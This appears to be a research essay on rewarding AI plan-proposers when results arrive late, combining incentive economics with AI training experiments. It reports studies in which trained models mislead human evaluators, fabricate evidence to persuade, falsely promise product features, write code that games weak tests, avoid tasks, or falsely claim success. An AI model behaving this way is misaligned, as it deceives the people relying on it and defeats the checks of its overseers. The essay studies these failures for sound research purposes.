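Suppose a company can choose between two plans. The quick plan adds 1 to its profits this quarter. The slow plan is worth 3, but the benefit takes five years to arrive and only half of it appears in the accounts. The other half is customer goodwill, which nobody measures.

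| How the company rewards the proposer | Quick plan | Slow plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured gain after one quarter | 1 | 0 |
| Full gain after five years | 1 | 3 |
| Measured gain after five years | 1 | 1.5 |
| Measured gain after five years, discounted at 15% a year | 1 | 0.75 |

The one-quarter window hurts the slow plan most. If the company waits five years to measure results, the slow plan wins even though half of its benefit goes unmeasured. The slow plan loses again if the proposer, or the firm that supplies it, also discounts later rewards heavily. At a discount rate of 4% a year, the last figure would be 1.23 and the slow plan would still win.

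An honest forecast of a slow result can earn as much reward as a forecast of a quick one, so rewarding accurate forecasts doesn't directly favor quick plans. But the company can score forecasts of quick results every quarter, so training improves those forecasts first. A decision-maker that trusts well-tested forecasts will then favor quick plans.

If developers record a zero for plans whose results haven't arrived yet, training pushes the proposer away from slow plans. If they leave those plans out, training doesn't penalize slow plans, but it doesn't teach the proposer to write good ones either.

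### Paying for one task out of two

Economists have studied this problem with human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses whether schools should pay teachers based on students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of what the tests covered.

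In the model, an agent divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best reward rate for the measured task is

rate = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, and *k* is how much effort the agent takes from the unmeasured task for each unit it adds to the measured one. Suppose *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is 3. If *k* is 0.2, the best rate of pay for the measured result is 0.4. If *k* is 0.5, the best rate is −0.5, so the employer should penalize the measured result even though it is valuable. If the two tasks help each other, *k* is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more than it would otherwise.

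Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder who can freely divide a fixed amount of attention between speed and care. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether it is careful, and a careless job is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, draws all of the builder's attention to speed. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no such bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The builder will still do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and has no reason to object to dividing it as the homeowner prefers.

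This remedy doesn't transfer well to training. A model that gets the same reward for every plan learns nothing from that reward, so it keeps the habits it got from earlier training. The nearest equivalent is to stop training on measured results where they would lead the model to neglect something essential, and to base rewards on the overseer's advance judgment of each plan instead.

Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results seems more useful here. When an employer can divide many small tasks between two workers, it should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, and tie only the first worker's pay strongly to results. A decision-maker could similarly train one proposer on quick results and another on advance judgments of its long-term plans, with a separate budget for each. Neither proposer would then have to trade one kind of plan against the other. The decision-maker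 would still have to choose the size of each budget, and the proposers' scores wouldn't help with that because they measure different things.

### Measures that respond to the wrong effort

A measure can distort effort even when the tasks don't compete. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that paying an agent on something other than the principal's objective generally gives worse than ideal incentives, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. How much worse depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

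In a simple version, a proposer puts effort *a* into quick benefits and effort *b* into slow ones. The decision-maker gains *a* + 3*b*, and the effort costs *a*²/2 + *b*²/2. With a perfect measure, the proposer would choose *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, for a net gain of 5. The table shows the best net gain the decision-maker can get with other measures.

| What the measure counts | Best reward rate | Net gain | Share of the possible gain |
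| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick effort | 1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Quick effort and useless effort, equally | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Quick and slow effort, equally | 2 | 4 | 80% |

The measure in the last row undervalues slow benefits by a factor of three but still achieves most of the possible gain. So a crude measure that includes some of the slow benefit can be much better than a precise one that omits it.

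A measure should be judged by how it responds once somebody tries to raise it. Past records can be misleading about this because nobody was trying to raise the measure at the time. Courty and Marschke describe a test that compares the correlation between a measure and the true goal before and after an organization starts paying for the measure. If people are distorting their work, the correlation should fall. Courty and Marschke found some evidence that it did in a large US job-training program.

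### The Job Training Partnership Act

That program began in 1982. More than 620 local centers trained economically disadvantaged people and had wide discretion over whom to admit and how to train them (Courty and Marschke, 2003, *Making Government Accountable*). Under the law, the Department of Labor was to measure the return on this training, which is the difference between what people earn over the rest of their working lives after training and what they would have earned without it. An experiment to estimate this return at just 16 centers took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million.

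The department instead counted how many people had a job on the day they officially left the program, and what they were paid. Centers that did well against a standard, adjusted for the local economy and the people they served, received modest budget increases.

An outcome measured on a single day is easy to game. Suppose a former trainee has a job half the time, and a training center can choose among three dates far enough apart to be independent. The trainee has an 87.5% chance of being employed on at least one of them, so good timing raises the measured success rate from 50% to 87.5% without helping anyone. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that such strategic reporting harmed the program's true goal, so it was not only an accounting trick.

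The department responded by changing the measures, and the centers adapted again. It began measuring employment three months after training, which seemed to encourage the intensive training that raises long-term earnings. But it also dropped a measure of cost, and a study by Marschke found that this canceled the benefit. Centers began to offer more vocational classes, which were the longest and most expensive training and produced the smallest gains in earnings.

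The program's successor checks outcomes six months after people leave, which makes it harder to manipulate results through timing. In its early years it compared earnings before and after training. Courty and Marschke point out that people's earnings tend to dip just before they enroll, so they would probably rise again even if the training were useless. A proposer rewarded for improvement could exploit the same pattern by submitting plans for whatever had just had an unusually bad quarter.

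### Easy cases and long-run effects

*Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) provides the best evidence on whether the quick measures tracked the real goal. It uses the experiment at the 16 centers, which randomly gave accepted applicants access to the program or kept them out for 18 months. The paper divides the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and work history, and compares each group's official measures with the effect of training on its earnings and employment after 18 and 30 months.

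The measures predicted almost nothing. The best explained 12% of the variation between groups, and most explained less than 5%. Among women, 15 of the 16 estimated relationships were negative, so groups that looked better on the official measures tended to gain slightly less. For example, each extra dollar in a group's average hourly wage on leaving was associated with an earnings gain $578 smaller over 18 months. Among men, 5 of the 16 relationships were negative. Only seven of the 32 relationships were significant even at the 10% level, four negative and three positive, so the safest reading is that the measures were close to noise.

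Centers could also raise their scores by choosing applicants who would find jobs anyway. Heinrich's case study of a Chicago-area agency, *Local Responses to Performance Incentives and Implications for Program Outcomes*, found that staff knew the targets well and appeared to screen applicants to meet them. But *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, by Heckman, Smith and Taber, found that case workers at a center in Corpus Christi, Texas, tended to favor the least employable applicants despite such incentives.

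Picking easy cases did little harm to the program's overall effect. Assuming training doesn't change how people rank by earnings, women between the 20th and 90th percentiles all gained about $800 over 18 months, so choosing the more employable among them lost little. The bottom fifth gained nothing. The targets were also meant to make staff work harder, but the data can't show whether they did.

Four of six similar studies reached a similar conclusion to Heckman and colleagues. The study most favorable to quick measures examined a program that trained people for a single occupation, home health care. Quick measures may work better when all the plans are of the same kind and the benefits come soon.

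### Cancer trials

Cancer research provides evidence on the effects of delay when the final result, survival, is easy to measure. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) note in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* that a trial usually has to continue until there is a clear difference in survival, which can take about a year for an advanced cancer and a decade for an early one. Companies normally apply for a patent before the trial, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of protected sales.

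Companies run far more short trials than long ones. The data included about 500 cancer prevention trials and more than 17,000 trials for patients with recurrent cancers. Across cancer types and stages, a five-year survival rate that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with roughly 9% less research.

The tendency to study advanced cancers was stronger in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones, as we would expect if commercial delay is part of the cause. Advanced cancers might also offer better scientific opportunities or have more desperate patients. Blood cancers, for which regulators have long accepted earlier measures such as blood counts, attracted more research than their survival times would otherwise suggest. By a rough calculation, Americans diagnosed with cancer in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

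The companies in this case earned money only from drugs that worked and did not game any measure, yet the delay alone changed which drugs they tried to develop. An AI proposer could have the same bias toward quick results even if its reward accurately measured outcomes.

### What AI developers can check

Developers choose training tasks partly by how quickly a computer can check the answer. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek described doing this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used reinforcement learning to train a model called R1-Zero on problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. The model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

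DeepSeek's R1 improved much less at software engineering, where it wasn't much better than the model it started from. Software tests are objective, but running them for a large program takes a long time, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on these tasks. That limit wasn't permanent, and Cursor has since trained Composer by reinforcement learning on real coding work.

Nobody scored the readability of R1-Zero's reasoning, which was hard to follow and mixed several languages. When DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping to one language, its answers became slightly less accurate, a small example of Holmstrom and Milgrom's competing tasks.

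There is some evidence that gains carry over to things the reward doesn't measure. In the 2026 work on inducing process supervision, for example, models got modestly better at finding wrong steps. These results don't show whether training on checkable tasks helps a model write a good five-year plan, which would take five years to test directly.

### Claims that nobody verifies

A decision-maker could account for slow benefits by rewarding the proposer for the ones it reports. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models an AI agent that works for one owner over many tasks and receives a bonus whenever it claims success. If nobody verifies the claims, any bonus makes claiming success the agent's best choice whether or not it succeeded, so the bonus gives it no reason to do the work. Su derives this by assuming that the agent maximizes its payment, and didn't observe it in a deployed system.

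The slow plan's benefits are hard to verify by the time the reward is due. A proposer could claim that the quick plan will also produce 3 in long-term goodwill and collect a reward of 4.

Su suggests using several independent checks. If each of two checks catches half of all false claims, only a quarter get past both. Su presents that quarter as an upper limit on the share of claimed successes that are false, but the share can be much higher. Suppose only 10% of tasks succeed, and the agent always claims success because the only penalty for a false claim is losing the bonus. Of every 1,000 claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. The owner pays for the 100 true claims and the 225 false ones that pass both checks, so 69% of the bonuses reward failures.

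Checks deter lying only if the penalty for being caught is large enough. In this example, the agent is caught three times as often as it gets away with a false claim, so lying stops being worthwhile when the penalty is more than a third of the bonus.

### Predicting the late result from early ones

Statisticians can sometimes estimate a late result from early measurements. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) use older records to learn how a set of early measurements predicts the final outcome. They apply that prediction to a new program and a comparison group, and the difference estimates the program's long-term effect. They could estimate the effect of a California job-training experiment on employment over nine years from the first year and a half of employment data, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for all nine years of data.

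The federal program's measures counted how many people had jobs, while the index compares people who had access to training with similar people who didn't. A comparison group removes the reward for choosing applicants who would have found work anyway, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the federal evidence.

The index is right only if the program affects the final outcome entirely through the early measurements. Training a proposer on the index gives it an incentive to break that condition. Suppose that in past projects, each unit of first-quarter profit went with a five-year total of 2, because well-run projects did well at both. The quick plan then scores 2, although it is worth 1. If the slow plan gains 0.2 in its first quarter, it scores 0.4, although it is worth 3.

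Adding measurements such as repeat orders and defect rates would help, because the slow plan should improve them early. But the proposer can learn to target these too, and the decision-maker can't tell whether they still predict the final result until the five years are up. The decision-maker should keep collecting final results for at least a random sample of plans, and refit the index as those results arrive.

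The index's accuracy in the California experiment shows that early measurements can be informative. Nobody there was paid according to the index, so the experiment doesn't show that such measurements stay informative once proposers are trained on them.

### Delayed payment

The decision-maker could wait before giving the reward, which works best when the agent will still be there to receive it. Su proposes a "tenure reserve", which an agent receives only if it stays in the job through a minimum number of reviews. Su also finds that an agent with enough to lose in the future will work hard now, even if cheating would bring a larger reward today.

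How much an agent must value the future to work honestly depends on how soon its shirking would be discovered. Suppose honest work is worth 2 to the agent each quarter, and shirking is worth 3 until the owner discovers it and ends the relationship. If discovery takes one quarter, the agent will work honestly as long as it values each quarter at least a third as much as the one before. If discovery takes five years, that figure rises to 95%. A reserve that pays out before the results arrive rewards the agent for staying in the job, whatever the plan achieves.

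Promising an AI system a future reward in its instructions probably won't help. In 240 trials with two language models on 60 tasks, Su found that persuasive talk of incentives had no detectable effect on success. All the tasks had answers Su could check, so the experiment doesn't cover plans whose results take a long time to appear.

Delayed results are hard to use in training mainly because the model will be obsolete by the time they arrive. If the result of a five-year plan arrives in late 2026, the plan was written before ChatGPT existed. Developers can still use the result to train a newer model, but that model will write different plans, and developers will learn little about its mistakes from the old results.

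### Prices and forecasts of distant results

A market could price a distant result today. Courty and Marschke note that a company can judge its chief executive by its share price, which reflects expected future profits as well as this year's. The job-training program had no comparable measure. Franchises use the same idea. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no incentive pay. Strong short-term incentives are safer for franchisees because they lose the business's future value if they ruin it for a quick profit.

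Traders only roughly correct the prices of contracts that pay out years later. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a plan succeeds after five years, its true value is 50 cents, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Over five years, money invested elsewhere would grow by 22%, so buying the contract is worthwhile only below about 41 cents, and betting against it only above about 59 cents. Between about 41 and 59 cents, traders have no financial reason to correct the price, so the decision-maker can't use it to tell a good plan from a slightly worse one. Paying interest on traders' deposits would narrow this range.

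A proposer paid according to today's price also gains by making traders too optimistic, as in a market that settles on its own final forecast. The decision-maker could instead base the payment on the price two years into the plan, when traders can see whether the product works. That shortens the wait and leaves less room for persuasion, though it doesn't eliminate either.

Paying for forecasts of the long-run effect has the same problem, because the forecasts can't be scored until the effect occurs. Proxy forecasting allows earlier payment by scoring forecasts against an early signal, but the rewards then depend on how well that signal predicts the long-run effect. A compromise would be to score each year's forecast against the following year's, made by different people with newer evidence, and the last forecast against the actual result. Errors that all the forecasters share could still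 go undetected until the final year.

### Who bears the wait

In *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995), Hanson answers critics who worried that researchers would wait too long for rewards from bets on scientific questions. He argues that research involves long and uncertain delays, so there is "a risk that someone must bear" however patrons fund it. Salaries leave nearly all of that risk with the patron and give researchers the worst incentives, while prizes for fundamental milestones put the risk on the researchers. Hanson leans towards such prizes for large laboratories, which can bear the risk cheaply by raising money from investors.

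The size of the company behind a proposer could therefore determine which plans the proposer favors. If the company gets a fixed share of the measured gain, a small one that pays 15% a year for capital prefers the quick plan, while a large one that pays 4% prefers the slow plan. The decision-maker can get the small company to prefer the slow plan by paying it partly in advance, but the decision-maker then takes back some of the risk.

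Hanson's claim that salaried researchers have the worst incentives conflicts with Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage. They differ on whether payment can depend on what matters. A milestone such as a working vaccine captures most of the benefit, so a prize for it is unlikely to push researchers towards something useless. Hanson also mentions rewards for more frequent, less fundamental milestones, which shorten the wait for payment. The more of these a decision-maker uses, the more its rewards resemble a short-term measure such as how many trainees have a job on the day their training ends.

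## What training experiments show about persuasion and results

If rewarding proposers for being selected teaches them to persuade, training a language model on people's approval should make its work more convincing but no better. Researchers have tested this directly, and have also trained models on simulated consequences, forecast accuracy and measured results.

### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an early test with two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. Having people rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, they used reward models trained on human judgments. For the programs,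 they gave a reward of 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked a program with about two simple tests of their own.

People then evaluated the outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
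| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff*, a later theoretical paper, puts the change in correctness at −1.8 points for the second row. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the later outputs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain this. The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, which the faulty code often passed.

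In an appendix, Wen and colleagues come closest to testing the central claim for outcome rewards. They repeated the training but rewarded the models for being correct, which for a program meant passing every test (34 per problem on average). Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and people approved far fewer wrong outputs than after approval training. The people evaluating programs also became better at knowing when to be confident.

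The question-answering model's reward, by contrast, depended only on its answer, so its arguments remained unconvincing and often left people unsure. If a decision-maker chooses between plans by reading them, a proposer trained to be right could therefore lose to a rival trained to win approval. Rewarding one proposer for results may achieve little if its rivals still learn from approval.

These models had 7 billion parameters, and the people judging them had only a few minutes, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). After approval training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a 48% increase, and all four kinds became more common in a simulated marketplace.

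### Rewarding a model for changing a juror's mind

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses the purest selection reward so far. The experiments used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor's only reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, apart from a small bonus for using the right format.

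With a juror who started out 10% in favor of conviction, the smaller of the two main models moved the juror by an average of 86 points after training, up from 49. The juror therefore ended at about 96%, averaged over the 100 trials held back for testing. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they hadn't trained for.

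Logical appeals and fabrication were both associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, and the reward didn't depend on which one the model used. Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, and the models became worse at recognizing the inventions as training went on. Asking a persuasive proposer to check its own plan may therefore not help, even if it answers as accurately as it can.

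The best remedy combined instructions on acceptable persuasion, a few clean examples and a penalty for misleading tactics. Training the models to detect fabrication didn't reliably make them more honest. These results all depended on AI judges. The same model served as both the juror and the auditor that counted fabrications, so the exact rates may not carry over to people.

### How persuasive AI is now

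The best evidence on AI persuading people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policy. The models received instructions on how to persuade but no special training for the task.

The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After the debaters had practiced against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, the gap was still 4.1 points. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI increased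 donations by 21 pence over the neutral chat, while professional fundraisers increased them by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also couldn't tell which persuaders were unreliable. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the other side had lied.

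Limiting the length of proposals might therefore help a decision-maker, although a short plan has less room for the details that a careful reviewer needs. Expertise may not offer much protection. The AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But even the more knowledgeable group were members of the public in an online study, and nobody has measured the gap for engineers reviewing a factory plan.

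The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. That is reassuring for politics but less so for plans, because a decision-maker who has signed a construction contract can't easily undo it after the effect fades.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

A developer can still use human ratings but collect them later, once the person knows how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that give shopping advice. In a typical case, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see all the features of the shop's three models. A chatbot trained on ratings given immediately after the chat learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution, so the customer left happy but bought one without it.

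Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a simulated outcome before the rating. A simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates the consequence, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and then a rater compares the chatbot's service with an alternative. The chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes because the simulated consequence doesn't depend on what it said about the product. Liang and colleagues show in theory that this works even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as the chatbot's words don't affect those mistakes.

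Another language model rated the chatbots during training, and 200 people tested them afterward. Each person got a shopping requirement, talked to a chatbot trained with one of the two methods, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after learning whether the product met the requirement. The utility score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

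| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most for anyone who approves plans. Before people knew the result, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The two also differed on separate tests for invented facts, where higher scores are better. The model trained on hindsight ratings averaged 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the original model.

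This is good evidence that delaying the judgment helps, but shopping is an easy case because a list of features settles whether a television is suitable. Judging factory plans in a simulator would be harder, since a proposer could learn to exploit the simulator's errors. The human test also had a version of the unchosen-plan problem. People who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't count against a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

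### Forecasters trained on real events

Other researchers have removed the rater and trained models on the accuracy of their forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which preceded *Future-as-Label*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later on 100,000 more generated by software. The reward was the negative Brier score. The researchers tested the model on 1,265 later questions. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and lower is better in both columns.

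| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved both accuracy and calibration, but the market still performed much better. The model's forecasts may still have contained information that market prices didn't reflect. In a simulation that bought or sold one share on every question and added a cent to the cost of each trade, trading on the model's forecasts made $52, a return of more than 10%, while trading on o1's made $39.

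Later experiments let the model look for its own evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search news articles and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved. On a test with several possible answers per question, training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771. Scores run higher on such questions, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. The model got better both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

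Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, ran a similar experiment on 2,113 Polymarket questions on which traders hadn't reached a consensus, hiding the market price from the model. Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and the trained model scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. Both scores are slightly worse than always answering 50%, so the lead is little evidence that the forecasts are useful. The market did better, at about 0.189. When Afifi and colleagues showed the models the price, all of them moved close to it and none reliably beat it.

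This matters for proposers because a new plan usually has no market price to copy. On contested questions without a market price, the best of these forecasters was well calibrated compared with its rivals, but its forecasts gave a decision-maker very little useful information. That might be partly because the questions were hard. A proposer should also know more about its own plan than an outsider knows about a foreign election.

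### A training formula that undoes the score

The training algorithm can make proper scores fail, whatever the forecaster's interests. GRPO, a common algorithm, draws several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores.

Suppose the model's forecasts for plan B are all close to 0.4, its true chance of success. If B succeeds, the higher forecasts in the group score better, so training pushes the forecast up. If B fails, training pushes it down. With the quadratic score, the upward push is proportional to 1 − forecast and the downward push is proportional to the forecast. At 0.4, the two balance on average:

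0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6 × 0.4.

Dividing by the spread makes every push the same size. Plan B fails more often than it succeeds, so its forecast drifts down towards 0. The forecast for plan A, which succeeds 60% of the time, drifts up towards 1.

Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the standard algorithm and no safeguards, many of the model's forecasts were exactly 0 or 1, and 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, 7.9% were that extreme. Ye and colleagues prove a version of the result for questions with more than two outcomes. In their tests, the division made the Brier score worse but hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right. Developers who check only whether a proposer ranked the best plan first could therefore miss the problem.

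A reward for being right also treats a confident mistake the same as a cautious one. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), such rewards can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves, and adding a Brier term counters this.

### Answers that leak into the evidence

Developers mostly train forecasters on past events, because waiting for new ones takes too long. During this training, the model must not see anything published after its forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested whether search engines' date filters can ensure this. They limited Google searches to pages from before each question opened, using 393 resolved questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With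 DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

Most leaks are mundane. For example, a 2016 article about North Korean missiles appeared beside a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a subtler leak in how search results are ranked. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned mostly pages about US politics, although the date only became famous in 2021.

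Leaks have a large effect on measured skill. On 93 questions, an untrained model scored 0.242 with clean pages, no better than with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks (lower is better). That improvement is larger than any from the training runs on yes-or-no questions. Leaks probably do more harm in training than in testing, because the model would learn from the reward to look for pages that give the answer away.

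Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed text dated after the forecast, and had another model check each remaining page. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, searched only a fixed collection of old news and found that the calibration gains carried over to other kinds of test. *FutureWorld* asks roughly 2,000 questions a day whose answers don't exist yet, so the answers can't leak, but it has to wait for them.

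A company that trains a proposer on its own past plans would need similar care, since later memos and budgets often mention how a plan turned out. Nobody measured whether the models trained in the forecasting experiments had become less persuasive, so the main question about proposers remains open.

### When the measured result is the wrong one

The programming half of Wen and colleagues' study also compared two rewards based on measured results, in this case whether programs passed tests, using the same kind of model and problem for both. When the reward depended on the two simplest tests, the model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. On one problem, its program passed 26.8% of the full tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the worse program passed all of the evaluator's own tests. When the reward depended on all the tests, the model wrote more correct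 programs and misled people less.

Rewarding results instead of approval helped only when the measure of results covered most of what mattered. The two simple tests also correlated better with people's verdicts than the full tests did (0.59 versus 0.49).

Other cases from 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. The ordinarily trained models in the MONA experiments gamed their measures, and Cursor's Composer learned to avoid tasks by making broken calls. These cases show that gaming happens in research settings and in at least one commercial product, but they don't show how common it is across the industry. The rates depend heavily on how easy the measure is to game and on whether developers look for gaming.

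### Tournaments between proposals

Google's Co-Scientist is an AI system that both proposes research plans and selects among them. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), it generates many hypotheses and research proposals for a scientist's goal, then ranks them so that scientists can focus on the most promising. Its Ranking agent compares pairs of proposals in a tournament, in some matches by simulating a scientific debate about them. The tournament favors matches between similar proposals and gives priority to new and highly ranked ones.

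The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks models in a similar way, gives the usual formulas. A proposal with rating *R*₁ should beat one with rating *R*₂ with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)),

and after each match its rating changes by *K* × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A proposal rated 1,200 has a 24% chance against one rated 1,400. If *K* is 32, it gains about 24 points for winning and loses about 8 for losing. The final ratings depend partly on the order of the matches.

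A high rating means that a proposal tends to win debates in front of an AI judge. Another component, the Reflection agent, looks for recurring problems in the tournament and uses them to improve its later reviews. Those reviews therefore reinforce what wins debates, as a selection reward would, even without a training signal. Expert scientists can add reviews to guide the ranking, which brings in outside knowledge, but these are still judgments made before anybody runs the experiment.

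It is unclear whether the ratings predict which proposals would work. Finding out would require testing random samples from both the top and bottom of the ranking, because even if the winners succeed in the laboratory, the lowest-ranked proposals might have done just as well. If 30% of the top proposals and 10% of the bottom ones worked, about 30 from each group would be enough for the gap in success rates to reach twice its standard error. Testing that many is affordable with cheap laboratory screens but not with clinical trials.

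### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to combine rival AI proposers, a human who chooses between them, and a reward that depends on the chosen plan's results.

| Work | Rival AI proposals? | Who judged the output | What the reward or rating depended on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues | No | People, after training | A stand-in for approval, or correctness |
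| Wei and colleagues | No | An AI juror | Change in the juror's belief |
| Liang and colleagues | Pairs of responses during training | AI raters, then people | Ratings before or after a simulated result |
| Afifi and colleagues | No | Nobody | Accuracy on real events |
| Co-Scientist | Yes | An AI judge, sometimes with expert reviews | Debates won |

An inexpensive first experiment could use programming tasks. Two models could each write a program and a short case for it, and a person with ten minutes could choose one. Some pairs of models would be rewarded for being chosen, and others for whether the chosen program passed the full tests. A third group would be rewarded based on forecasts of that result, with weighted scores and an occasional random choice. Researchers could count how often people picked the working program when only one of the two worked. If people picked it 60% of the time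 after one kind of training and 75% after another, the gap would be twice its standard error with about 76 such choices for each kind.

Running a rejected program takes almost no resources, so the researchers could also test every program that people turned down and learn how much each choice gave up. A company that rejects a factory plan never finds this out.
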